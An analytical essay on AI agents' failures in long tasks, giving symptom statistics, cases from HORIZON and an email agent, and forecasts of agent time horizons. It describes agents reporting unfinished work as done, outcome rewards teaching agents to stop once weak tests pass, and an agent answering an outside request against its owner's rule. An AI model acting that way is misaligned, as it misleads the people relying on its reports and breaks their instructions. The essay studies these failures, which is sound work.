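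Chen and colleagues list three typical failures of agents on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished job done, and drifting from the goal. Other studies add repeating failed actions and misjudging the quality of results. Each of these failures has more than one possible cause. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 runs, which usually showed two or three visible symptoms each, and compared those symptoms with the original mistakes that led to them.

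| Symptom | Runs | Most frequent first mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 33 | wrong decision 17, invention 7, misread observation 6 |
| Drifting from the task | 15 | faulty handover 6, defective task statement 3, wrong decision 3 |
| Stopping too early | 22 | wrong decision 8, tool problem 4, invention 3 |
| Checking too little or not at all | 44 | wrong decision 15, invention 14, misread observation 8 |
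| Approving a wrong result | 44 | wrong decision 16, invention 16, faulty handover 6 |

Limited context doesn't explain every case in which an agent loses the goal. In nine of the 15 runs that drifted, the trouble began when one agent passed the task to others, so the agents doing the work may never have had the right goal. Wang, Bai and colleagues recount a different case from a study of OpenClaw, an agent system that handled email. The owner told the agent never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns it answered a polite one, although the rule was still in its context, so a larger window would not have helped. The agent may have used its long context badly, or its training may have included too few sessions in which an early rule mattered hundreds of turns later, but one record isn't enough to tell which.

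Repeated failed actions fit weak self-correction best. In one of HORIZON's web tasks, an agent got an error page, remarked that the address might be wrong, and then requested the same address again. In the multi-agent runs, a coordinator often noticed a loop and made a new plan, but the plan kept the mistaken belief behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form. Self-conditioning would also cause repetition, by making the agent copy its earlier failures. Training data is a third possibility, since the K2 Team almost eliminated one kind of loop by adding examples of an agent waiting for a slow program. To separate these causes, researchers could delete the failed attempts from the history but leave the mistaken belief in place. If the agent still made the same attempt, the belief would be the cause.

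When an agent declares unfinished work done, the immediate cause is weak checking. An agent in HORIZON saved a list of files to disk, saw that the command had printed nothing and reported that there were no files. Reading the saved list would have corrected the mistake. Training could encourage this habit in two ways. Dang and colleagues' agents stopped too early when they had learned only from the beginnings of trajectories. Outcome rewards could also teach an agent to stop as soon as the tests pass, even if the tests don't cover the whole task. Such an agent would produce work that looks finished but isn't, which is what OpenAI's researchers report. TechRadar also writes that apparently completed tasks can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. But an agent that simply misjudged its progress would produce the same kind of work, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two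 explanations.

Task length explains poor judgement of quality less well than it explains the other failures, because agents also judge quality poorly in short tasks. The failure fits the rival view that long tasks demand different abilities, but it also fits an explanation based on training, since reinforcement learning has mostly used work that a program can check. If the cause is a shortage of training signal, models should improve quickly wherever developers find a reliable way to score judgement. Better scoring should help much less if the obstacle is the ability itself.

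### The case that these failures are disappearing

Most of the detailed records of failure come from models of 2025 or earlier, and forecasts about agents have quickly gone out of date. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative. Blockchain News reports that by May Mythos Preview's 80% horizon had matched the superforecasters' median prediction for the end of 2026. Reliability therefore improved faster than forecasters expected, though the 80% horizon was still far shorter than the 50% horizon.

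Agents have also improved rapidly on OpenAI's own tasks. The two success rates for each month allow a rough estimate of the 50% horizon. Between March and October, it rose from about 35 minutes to about 2.2 hours on a Weibull curve, and from about 51 minutes to about 2.2 hours on METR's curve. That is a rise of 2.6 to 3.8 times in seven months, or a doubling every four to five months, close to the pace on METR's benchmark. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the March estimates fall outside the range that OpenAI measured. The kinds of task that researchers give to agents may also have changed.

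Naam reaches a less optimistic conclusion from the same company's data, using a shorter period and a stricter standard. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The figures would understate progress if researchers gave agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improved, but that would also be true at 50%. The difference between the 80% and 50% results therefore suggests that occasional failures on short, ordinary tasks may be disappearing more slowly than frequent failures on long ones.

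Faster development could shrink both. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, mainly as an assistant to people. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop progress within 12 months, but has little confidence in that judgement. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

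The estimate also relies on an index of tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that it may overstate real improvement. A faster rise on such tasks shows that agents are making fewer mistakes that a program can catch, but not whether they are getting better at choosing a research direction or recognising a poor design. Developers still have few reliable scores for training or measuring those skills.
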